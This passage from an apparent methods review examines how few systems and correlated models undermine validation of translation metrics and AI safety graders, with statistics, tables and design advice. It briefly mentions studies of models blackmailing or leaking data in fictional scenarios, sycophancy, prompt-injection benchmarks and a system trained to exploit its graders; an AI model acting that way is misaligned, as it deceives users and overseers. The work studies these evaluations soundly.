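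The learned metrics still performed well, and two of them, MetricX-24-Hybrid and XCOMET, were in the top group. COMET-22 was trained for its main task on ratings of contest systems from 2017 to 2019, before language models were commonly used for translation, yet it averaged 0.688, well ahead of BLEU. So an old grader can still work on a new population of systems. It may help that these metrics were trained to predict ratings of meaning, which language models can convey correctly in many wordings, while BLEU depends on the wording.

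This success is limited because the three comparisons involved few systems, and people rated only some of the submissions, chosen mostly for their high scores on existing metrics. If a metric had badly underrated an unusual system, people would have been less likely to rate that system.

### Systems trained to please the metric

The next year's contest included a system trained using such metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, first ranked the submissions automatically. For most languages they averaged five graders: two AI judges given the same prompt, called GEMBA, and three learned metrics, including a version of XCOMET. Human raters then scored a subset of the submissions in 16 language pairs.

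Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded high scores on a larger version of XCOMET and on GEMBA run with another language model. In 14 of those 15 pairs, people gave at least one other machine system a higher average score. Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically tied with the top entry in only two.

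The table shows five of the pairs. In each, people rated 18 machine systems on a scale from 0 to 100. The taus are calculated from the published averages and compare the automatic ranking of those 18 systems with the human ranking.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place by human rating | Its human score | Best system's human score | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4th | 78.7 | 79.4 | 0.66 |
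| Icelandic | 4th | 63.2 | 77.6 | 0.83 |
| Estonian | 5th | 70.3 | 78.8 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 7th | 79.9 | 85.8 | 0.48 |
| Egyptian Arabic | joint 12th | 3.2 | 77.0 | −0.20 |

On Icelandic, the automatic ranking had a tau of 0.83 but put the wrong system first. That system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored more than 14 points below the best system on the human scale. Only three of the 13 reversed pairs involved it, so the mistake barely lowered a tau computed over all 153 pairs. On Italian, the mistake was trivial. Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system, and the best of the smaller open models in ten language pairs, so the graders were mostly exaggerating a real lead.

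Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on the graders may explain the gap. They saw similar falls for other systems, some of which had also used metrics for training or for choosing among candidate translations. Some fall was likely anyway, because whichever system tops an imperfect ranking will tend to do less well by another measure. But luck is unlikely to explain why the same system came first almost everywhere and then fell in nearly every language.

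Ratings of more ordinary systems would not have exposed this weakness. A metric can be accurate on every translation from systems that weren't optimized for it and still fail on translations selected to score well, because that selection favors the metric's errors along with real quality. Once people trust a metric, developers optimize for it, as most entrants in the 2005 contest had done with BLEU, and this changes the kind of translations being graded. XCOMET had also overrated some systems in 2023, so such errors may have causes other than training on the metric.

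The result for Egyptian Arabic had another probable cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect. Learned metrics that receive no label for the target language can easily miss that error. The AI judges' prompt did name the target language, but the combined ranking still put 60% of the untied pairs in the opposite order from human raters. Noisy ratings probably don't explain this, because the annotators' scores on a shared set of translations had a correlation of 0.96. The task had changed, and a validation on translations into other languages could not have tested the new task, however many systems it included.

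### How the mix of systems changes the result

A metric's correlation can also fall without any new kind of error, simply because the systems now differ from one another in other ways. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, study this in translation. The experts' score in recent contests adds up penalties for errors of adequacy and errors of fluency. Let σ_a² and σ_f² be the variances of the two penalties across the systems. The balance between them is

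β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

If the two penalties are uncorrelated across systems, a metric that measures adequacy perfectly and ignores fluency has a correlation of √β with the total score. If one year's systems differ mostly in adequacy, with a standard deviation of 2 for the adequacy penalty and 1 for the fluency penalty, β is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.89. If the next year's systems differ mostly in fluency, with standard deviations of 1 for adequacy and 2 for fluency, β is 0.2 and the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric still measures adequacy perfectly.

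Shayegh and Kazemi found that the balance differed considerably between contest data sets, and they describe the rated systems as a small, filtered sample that does not represent the true range. They correct for this by weighting the systems so that β reaches a chosen value, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. This can correct the proportions if the sample has too many systems of one sort, but it cannot make up for a missing sort, because β can only reach values between the lowest and highest found for any two of the rated systems. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of systems, which is 1/Σw² when the weights w add up to one.

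More systems of the old kind would therefore help if the wrong balance came from an unlucky sample, but not if new systems differed from each other in new ways, for example mainly in meaning because developers had solved most problems of fluency.

### What reaches print

These cases cannot show how often metrics fail on new systems, because researchers have more reason to publish a failure than a confirmation. Suppose that 20% of re-tests find a serious failure, and that researchers publish 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Half of the published re-tests would then report serious failures.

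First validations have the opposite bias. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) compared the original validations of ten well-known metrics or pairs of metrics, from BLEU to recent AI judges. These validations generally reported good correlations with human judgments, but on different tasks, with different coefficients, and sometimes for single outputs instead of systems. Developers would probably have revised or dropped a metric that correlated badly, so published first results are too high on average, and a re-test on the same kind of system would usually find a lower correlation. Comparing an inflated first result with a re-test that was published because its result was bad therefore exaggerates the effect of new systems.

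Annual contests are less exposed to this bias because the organizers publish whatever they find. The good result for learned metrics in 2024 came from one of these contests. But organizers can rarely afford to have people rate every submission. In 2025 they aimed for 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight smaller open models with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places in order of automatic score. For English to Japanese, people did not rate 25 of the systems, so the organizers could not tell whether the metrics had underrated a good system among them, as BLEU had underrated Systran.

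## Safety measures compared on few models

Researchers who study translation metrics get new systems every year, along with people paid to rate them. Researchers who measure safety, such as how often a model helps with a harmful task or deceives its user, usually have fewer models and far fewer human labels, but they still draw conclusions from how those few models rank.

### Why safety studies have so few models

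Safety tests can be expensive to run. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, uses one AI model, the auditor, to simulate a user and a set of tools for the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts. Each model therefore received 1,086 scores but adds only one point to a correlation across models.

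Some models cannot complete the safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks using 22 models. Two of the benchmarks work only with models that can call tools. One of these produced scores for 19 models and the other for five. On a third benchmark, one model gave unreadable answers to 21% of the items, so the researchers excluded that model. Only 18 models had scores on all three of the more widely completed benchmarks.

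Invalid answers also make the scores uncertain. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers to only 116 of 300 items. It behaved safely on 32% of those, but its score over all 300 could be anywhere from 12%, if every invalid answer counts as unsafe, to 74%, if every one counts as safe.

Four developers supplied 15 of the 22 models, with six from OpenAI and three each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team.

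Human labels of harm are scarce because harmful outputs are often rare and someone has to read many harmless ones to find them. If one response in a hundred were harmful, finding 50 harmful ones would mean labeling about 5,000. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, five raters labeled 73 responses and judged nine of them sycophantic. The AI judge missed three of the nine, and with so few examples, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 7% to 70%. Rare harms also require many test prompts, a separate limit that Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

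### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. The four benchmarks measure different things:

- R-Judge gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent ignores instructions planted in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

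The researchers ran each benchmark with its official code, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient.

Across 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge's specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, was +0.02. With only seven models, it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models better at recognizing harmless behavior were also more willing to do harm.

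The original result was already weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 in 14% of cases. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, close to the 27% expected from unrelated rankings (1,344 of 5,040 orderings).

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell even further, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. Here, calculating an exact p-value would not have helped, because 0.85 on nine models is significant at the 1% level. But that calculation assumes independent models and a single correlation chosen in advance. The first nine models were not a random sample, and R-Judge alone yields several scores that could be compared with several other tests.

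Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. On 21 models, a combined score on two knowledge tests correlated at −0.44 with safe behavior, which suggested that more capable models behaved worse. On 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so even with 40 models it is unclear whether the relationship really weakened.

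Measuring each model more precisely would not have prevented most of these problems. For R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the test items into halves and compared the models' scores on each half. After correcting for the halves being shorter than the full tests, they found correlations of at least 0.96 between the halves. The models' relative scores on each benchmark were therefore fairly stable across test items, but the correlation between benchmarks depended on which models were in the study.

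These results are all correlations between benchmarks or other automated tests. None compares a grader with people, so they don't show whether any of the graders is accurate. Disagreement between the benchmarks isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can be good at recognizing harm and still take part in it.

The effect of sample size also applies to validating graders. A correlation on seven models is unreliable whether the second ranking comes from another benchmark or from human ratings, and Perlitz and colleagues found similar instability among general benchmarks. The size of the swings applies less directly, because correlations vary most when the true value is near zero. With the same number of models, the correlation for a grader whose true value is 0.8 would show only about a third to a half as much random variation as one whose true value is near zero.

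### Several models from one developer

Wang and colleagues also removed one developer's models at a time from the set of 18 and recalculated the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Based on the published scores, it was lowest without OpenAI's six models and highest without Meta's three.

Two of Meta's models account for much of the second change. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B labeled nearly every harmless record unsafe, with specificities of 0.04 and 0.11, but ranked first and third on AgentHarm. Their AgentHarm scores may partly reflect a lack of ability, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. Whatever the cause, the two models are not independent evidence about how the benchmarks are related, because they belong to the same family and show the same unusual combination of scores.

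A rough formula shows how much such resemblance matters. Suppose that two scores are unrelated, but that models from the same developer resemble each other on both. Let c₁ and c₂ be the correlations between models from the same developer on the first and second scores, and let n_g be the number of models from developer g. The n models then provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

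n_eff = n² / (n + c₁c₂ · Σ n_g(n_g − 1))

One developer supplied six of the 18 models, two supplied three each, one supplied two, and four supplied one each, so the sum is 44. If c₁ and c₂ are both 0.7, the 18 models count as about eight independent models. If models from the same developer are identical on both scores, they count as about five.

The larger follow-up gives a rough idea of realistic values for c₁ and c₂. Among 33 models from seven developers, after adjustment for scores on the knowledge tests, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in rank on the blackmail and leaking test and about 57% on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. With those values, the 18 models would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones. This estimate is approximate because each developer contributed few models and the knowledge tests may have missed differences in ability.

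The relationship between two scores can also differ between developers. Among OpenAI's eight models, those that scored better on the knowledge tests tended to behave more safely in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of +0.59. The correlation was −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models, though a result from only four models is not decisive. If these differences between developers are real, the overall correlation depends on how many models each developer contributes.

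The same dependence affects the validation of a judge against people. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna, the judge that favored Anthropic's systems, made similar errors on all three. Testing three more Anthropic systems would probably have given more evidence about that bias, but little about how Luna grades systems from a developer outside the study.

### A constant answer that beat five models

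R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are labeled unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

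The constant answer had a higher F1 than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the harmless records but missed more of the unsafe ones, so its F1 was 0.702, barely above that of the constant answer.

F1 ignores harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. A model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which rises with π, the share of unsafe records. If 90% of the records were unsafe, it would score 0.95. The same model would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on harmless ones, and zero on Cohen's kappa.

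Testing more models would not correct this flaw. It also affects comparisons of a safety judge with human labels, because a judge that flags everything can have a fairly good F1 score.

### The association that held up

Wang and colleagues also checked whether three of the benchmarks predicted results on three outside tests: ordinary customer-service tasks, the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests under adversarial prompting. Because capable models might do well on several tests at once, the researchers adjusted for capability, using a composite of MMLU and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They converted all the scores to ranks, removed the part of each safety ranking that the capability ranking predicted, and correlated what was left.

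Of the nine main comparisons, only AgentHarm with StrongREJECT gave a clear result. The adjusted correlation was +0.72 on 19 models, with a permutation p-value of 0.0005. This would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does, because they designed later stages after seeing earlier results.

Resampling the eight developers, rather than treating the 19 models as independent, gave a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. The data therefore favor a positive relationship but barely constrain its strength. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and giving both a safety score of 0.90 would lower the correlation to +0.46 and widen the interval to −0.22 to +0.90.

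The result is also less surprising because AgentHarm and StrongREJECT both measure compliance with harmful requests and both used OpenAI models as graders. Wang and colleagues read it as evidence that the two tests measure something similar, not that either measures safety in general. When they replaced the StrongREJECT grader with a Gemini model, the tested models' new scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, so the choice between those two graders made little difference, but the comparison involved no human labels.

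The other eight adjusted correlations were not significant, but the study could easily have missed real relationships. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4.

### A prediction tested on five models

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a benchmark of medical answers, includes a test so small that it had little chance of detecting the effect it was designed to detect. The benchmark gave AI models 22 pairs of clinical cases, each written once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. An AI evaluator scored how much important information each answer left out. The gap between the two scores measures how much more a model withheld from patients than from doctors.

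Before the main run, Gringras ranked six models by how much safety training they appeared to have had, and preregistered the prediction that models with more safety training would have larger gaps. The registered plan excluded GPT-5.2 because that model often returned empty answers, which left five models. The Spearman correlation between apparent safety training and gap size was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475.

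Gringras notes that significance would have required a correlation above 0.90. By an exact count, 0.90 itself would also be significant, so the models would have had to follow the predicted order perfectly or with a single pair of neighbors swapped. A moderately strong relationship would usually fall short of that, as would a mediocre grader tested on five systems.

A non-significant result from such a test is little evidence against the prediction. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to count as negligible, but could not establish that it was. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85.

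The order of the models also depended on the grader. The evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the five models, and its own answers had the largest gap under its grading, 0.65. When the study's second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, Claude's gap fell to 0.06 and Llama 4's rose from 0.38 to 0.83. Llama 4 had the least safety training in the registered ranking. If it had the largest gap under Gemini, as seems likely, the correlation could not be above zero, whatever the order of the other four models.

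Two physicians graded 100 of the answers. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by weighted kappa (which counts small disagreements less than large ones), was 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 between the two physicians. Their grades support Gemini's use of that scoring guide on single answers, but do little to validate the Claude evaluator, which produced the main results and had scored only seven of those 100 answers. On a larger set, Gemini found no omission in 87% of the cases where Claude found one.

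### Checks on automated behavior graders

Anthropic relies heavily on automated graders of behavior. One such tool, Petri, has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published scores for 14 models on 111 scenarios and called the evaluation "very provisional". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. A comparison this close depends on Petri's judge treating both developers' models alike.

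For the second version, Anthropic used judges from three developers: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one judge's bias but leaves errors that all three share. The test of the second version's more realistic scenarios covered ten models. Neither version's announcement compares the judges' scores with human labels, though the first refers readers to a technical report for the full method.

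Anthropic researchers gave more detail about how they checked Bloom, a related tool that generates many scenarios for one chosen behavior and measures how often it appears. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models on four behaviors. To check the judge, the researchers hand-labeled 40 transcripts and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

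A Fisher-type interval for the best judge runs from about 0.72 to 0.93 if the transcripts are independent. Several features of the check probably raised the correlation:

- Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates.
- The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying failures of the two Claude models that came out on top.
- They picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores.

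The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviors, or about three each, so they show very little about the judge's accuracy on any one behavior. They test agreement on single transcripts, and there are too few of them to check whether the judge would rank the 16 models as people would.

In a second check, which didn't need human labels for each transcript, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to show one of ten odd behaviors, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom scored it higher than the same model without the instructions. Bloom did so for nine of the ten behaviors. For the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect pronounced behaviors. But the test is much easier than ranking two commercial models that differ slightly, and all the altered models were versions of Claude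 Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In the one published comparison of rankings, Bloom ranked four Claude models for bias in their own favor in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The earlier evaluation was not a human ranking, and the researchers had given Bloom examples modeled on it, so the match is stronger evidence that Bloom can reproduce that evaluation than that either is correct.

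The ranking also changed with Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they show no agreement. Across four levels of reasoning effort for the model that runs the evaluation, W was 0.38, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.17 between pairs of levels. Across four conversation lengths, W was 0.63, for an average correlation of 0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, so its place in the ranking was more stable than the order of the other three models.

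Other studies check one judge against another. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored the same Petri-style transcripts for harmful compliance, sycophancy and cheating on tasks. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, OpenAI's o3 ranked 20 models almost exactly as three other judges did, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.99. The confidence intervals for these correlations come from resampling the prompts but not the models.

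Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that people would produce the same ranking. In *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support, three AI judges generally agreed more with one another than with human raters. *MindEval* suggests that the judges may have detected something the raters missed, but the judges may instead have shared the same errors.

Even good agreement with human labels may not hold for new models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges are less accurate on models that were not used to validate them. Its human labels cover only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so its accuracy figures do not measure how the judges perform on all of a model's outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that safety judges can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar styles of writing.

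## How to design a validation that supports its conclusion

The number of systems a validation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Five systems can be enough to rank those same five, but a claim about next year's models can require dozens.

### Ordering a fixed set of systems

Suppose a team wants to order five finished models and will use the grader for nothing else. A grader that agrees poorly with people on single outputs can still do this if it scores enough items. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores on single outputs, and let d be the gap between two systems, in standard deviations of the human scores. With m independent items per system, the grader puts the two in the right order with probability

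Φ(ρd√(m/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of only 0.2 and a gap of 0.3, the probability is 66% with 100 items, 91% with 1,000 and 99.9% with 5,000. If the five models are evenly spaced 0.3 apart, 5,000 items give a better than 99% chance of getting the whole order right. A gap half as wide would take four times as many items.

This only works if the grader treats all the systems alike. If it has a separate error for each system, with a standard deviation of just 0.05 on its item-score scale, the chance of ordering two neighbors correctly never rises above 80%. Clear gaps between systems help here too, since doubling the gap raises that maximum to 96%.

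### How many systems a general claim needs

For a claim about other systems, one can solve the Fisher-type interval formula for the number of systems needed to keep the interval's lower limit above a chosen value.

| Observed tau | Systems needed for a lower limit above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 86 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.7 | 21 | 60 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 10 | 15 | 36 |

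A team that observes a tau of 0.8 needs 36 systems to conclude with the usual confidence that the grader ranks at least 85% of pairs correctly (a tau of 0.7). Planning for exactly 36 is risky, because if the grader's true tau is 0.8, the observed tau will fall below 0.8 about half the time, and the lower confidence limit will then fall below 0.7. The team needs about 69 systems for an 80% chance of keeping that limit at 0.7 or above.

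These counts assume independent systems, and models from one developer count for less than their number because a grader tends to make similar errors on them. For D developers with g models each, the earlier formula for the effective number of models becomes

n_eff = gD / (1 + c₁c₂(g − 1))

where c₁ and c₂ are the correlations between models from the same developer on the two scores. The formula is exact only for unrelated scores, so it is a rough guide for a good grader. The follow-up data of Wang and colleagues suggested a product c₁c₂ of about 0.19. At that value, 36 models from six developers count as about 18. Adding more models from the same six developers can never bring the total above 31, because n_eff approaches D/(c₁c₂) as g grows. Twelve developers with six models each would be enough.

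The common advice to use at least ten models, which Perlitz and colleagues also give, looks reasonable. With ten independent models and an observed tau of 0.8, the interval for tau runs from 0.52 to 0.93. That rules out a worthless grader, but the true share of correctly ordered pairs could be from 76% to 96%. If the ten models come from two developers with five each, they count as only about six independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.18 to 0.97. Ten models are enough to reject a bad grader if they come from many developers and nobody chose the grader for its result on them.

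### Using versions of one system

Few fields have 36 independent systems with human ratings, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from the systems they have. One way is to count successive versions of a system as separate systems, as Wu and colleagues did with Google Translate.

Old versions are cheap to collect, and comparing them resembles a common use of graders, in which a developer decides whether a new version beats the current one. But Wu and colleagues had to assume that newer versions were better. If that is true of only 90% of pairs, and a metric's mistakes are unrelated to the exceptions, a metric with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

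0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

COMET-22's 73.9% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 80%, and BLEU's 68.2% to about 73%. COMET-22 still ranks above BLEU, but we can't treat either figure as an accuracy until people have rated at least some of the versions.

The other weakness is that all the versions come from one developer. Testing on sixty of them may show how well a metric tracks Google's improvements, but it can show little about whether the metric favors Google's systems over a competitor's. Saved checkpoints from a single training run have the same limitation. They also tend to range from very poor to good, so many of the pairs are easy to rank.

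Results from versions can also depend heavily on the task. MS-COMET-QE-22, a metric that needs no reference translation, had the highest accuracy of the eight metrics for translation into Chinese (78.6%) and the lowest for translation into English (57.4%).

### Building synthetic systems

Another approach is to build new systems from existing outputs. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* to correct the imbalance between adequacy and fluency in the WMT data. Averaged over five data sets, the variance of the systems' scores was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

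Given K real systems, they sorted the K translations of each sentence by human adequacy score. The first synthetic system received the most adequate translation of every sentence, the second the next most adequate, and so on. They then did the same with fluency. This produced 2K synthetic systems with large differences in both qualities and needed no new human ratings.

The new mix of systems changed which metric looked better. On the real systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics, 0.889, while a version of MetricX that the researchers trained came seventh with 0.862. On the synthetic systems, the MetricX version rose to third with 0.833 and CometKiwi fell to seventh with 0.805. A team that saw only the first ranking could easily mistake the effect of the mix for a difference in the metrics' quality.

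Synthetic systems are useful for testing this kind of sensitivity, but they should not count towards n. Shayegh and colleagues warn that their synthetic sets may not represent real systems, and use them only to analyze the balance between adequacy and fluency. Two further problems follow from the construction:

- Sorting creates unrealistically wide gaps. If five systems were equally good and their scores on each sentence were independent and normally distributed, the best synthetic system would still beat the worst by 2.3 standard deviations.
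- Each synthetic system mixes outputs from many real ones. If a grader overrates one developer's style, sorting spreads the error over several synthetic systems and makes it harder to see.

### Giving partial credit for uncertain pairs

Soft pairwise accuracy, the measure WMT adopted in 2024, keeps the same set of systems and penalizes a grader only slightly for reversing the order of two systems that people could barely tell apart.

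Thompson and colleagues tested it on six data sets from 2022 and 2023, with 12 to 15 systems each. On average, they found 31% more significant differences between metrics with it than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. It also needed fewer rated sentences. When they resampled the sentences for two strong metrics, XCOMET and MetricX-23, the confidence intervals were narrower and reached their final width sooner.

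The measure depends on p-values, which reflect the number of items as well as the size of the difference. Suppose people rate 100 items and slightly prefer system i, with a p-value of 0.30. A grader that exactly reproduced the human scores on those items would get full credit for this pair. If it scored 10,000 items and found the same average difference, its p-value would be almost zero and its credit would fall to 0.70, even though its estimate had become more precise. People and graders should therefore score the same items with this measure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (August 2026) calls the measure a heuristic because a p-value is neither an effect size nor a calibrated probability.

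Soft pairwise accuracy reduces the penalty for noisy human rankings, but it does not add systems either.

### Correcting the grader with a sample of human labels

All of these methods try to establish in advance that a grader will treat a new system as it treated the old ones. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by measuring the grader's error on the new system itself. For a single system it works like this:

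1. Let the grader score a large number of outputs.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs from the same source and have people label them.
3. Run the grader on that sample too, and calculate the average difference between the human labels and the grader's scores.
4. Add this difference to the grader's average on the large set.

With N outputs that only the grader has scored and n that people have labeled as well, the estimate is

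(grader's average on the N outputs) + (human average − grader's average on the n outputs)

Suppose an AI judge passes 72% of 10,000 unlabeled answers. On a random sample of 200 labeled answers, it passes 74%, while people pass 66%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 64%. Because the sample is random, the correction is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

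A weak judge can add more noise than it removes, so the usual version multiplies the grader's scores by a weight λ in both places. A λ of 0 ignores the grader and a λ of 1 gives the simple estimate. The best value is

λ = Cov(human, grader) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(grader))

In the example, suppose the judge passed 22 of the answers that people failed, and failed 6 that people passed. The best λ is then 0.72 and the estimate is 64.6%, with a margin of 4.8 points either way. The 200 labels alone would give 66% with a margin of 6.6 points. Matching the smaller margin without the judge would take about 367 labels.

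Two systems can be compared by applying the same correction to the difference between their scores on each item. The fraction of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in grader scores, provided the unlabeled set is much larger than the labeled one. The result does not depend on how many systems an earlier validation included, but every new system needs its own human labels.

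Two further papers extend the method from pairs to whole rankings. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) gives each model a range of possible ranks, such as second to fourth, that contains the true rank with a guaranteed probability. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also provides a way to choose which comparisons people should label next. It includes a theorem that people must keep labeling comparisons, because even a very accurate judge cannot reproduce the noise in individual human preferences.

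### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* scores metrics by how much human annotation they save. For each pair of systems, it calculates the squared correlation across items between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then averages over all pairs. The study used six WMT data sets with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics each.

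| Data set | Metric | System-level correlation (Pearson) | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | eBLEU | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL (trained on expert error ratings) | 0.94 | 15.5% |
| English–German, 2022 | BLEU | 0.69 | 1.3% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | MetricX-XXL (trained on 0–100 ratings) | 0.98 | 6.4% |

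The best metric on each of these data sets saved between 9% and 19% of the labels. In the last row, a metric with a system-level correlation of 0.98 saved only 6%. Averaging over more than a thousand sentences had removed the noise from its system scores, but the saving depends on how well a metric predicts the difference between two translations of a single sentence, and even good metrics do this poorly. A correlation of 0.25 on those differences saves 6% of the labels.

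This score measures something narrower than a system-level correlation does. Because it squares the correlation, a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation can score as well as one that consistently prefers the better one. That is acceptable when human labels correct the metric, but seriously misleading when the metric is used alone. The study warns that its score cannot replace the usual measures.

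To test the correction, the researchers treated all the rated translations in a data set as the full population, drew samples from it and checked how often the intervals contained the true difference. Intervals based only on GEMBA, the AI judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

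With very small samples, the standard test can find false differences too often. In simulations with 20 labels and two equally good systems, it found a difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test that flips the signs of the differences stayed close to 5%. Having both systems answer the same items also reduces the variance of the corrected estimate. When they answered different items, the variance was 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the data set.

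### Why the saving is limited for the best models

Even a strong judge can save at most half the labels if it is no more accurate than the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved this for right-or-wrong scores in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Their theorem applies when the share of outputs on which the judge gives the correct verdict is at least 0.5 but no higher than the share of the system's outputs that are correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then at most 0.5, which limits the saving to half. They also proved that no other unbiased method that uses only these scores can do better than prediction-powered inference.

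A system that is right 90% of the time shows where the limit comes from. A judge that passes everything agrees with the truth on 90% of the system's answers but gives no information about which ones are wrong, so it saves no labels. The most useful judge with 90% agreement fails every wrong answer, and its only errors are right answers that it also fails. Of 100 answers, it passes 80 right ones and fails 10 right ones and 10 wrong ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so even this judge saves only 44% of the labels. If the judge's agreement rate keeps matching the system's accuracy, this saving approaches 50% as the accuracy approaches 100%.

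Dorner and colleagues measured the possible saving on MMLU and MT-Bench. When judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Letting judges give probabilities instead increased the saving somewhat. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, not on which models are used, and people usually most want to evaluate the newest systems.

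High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will rank systems correctly without labels. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are right on every question the judge gets right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it ranks the models in reverse order. A judge with 95% agreement on every system can score one up to 5 points too high and another up to 5 points too low, so its ranking is certain to be right only for systems more than 10 points apart.

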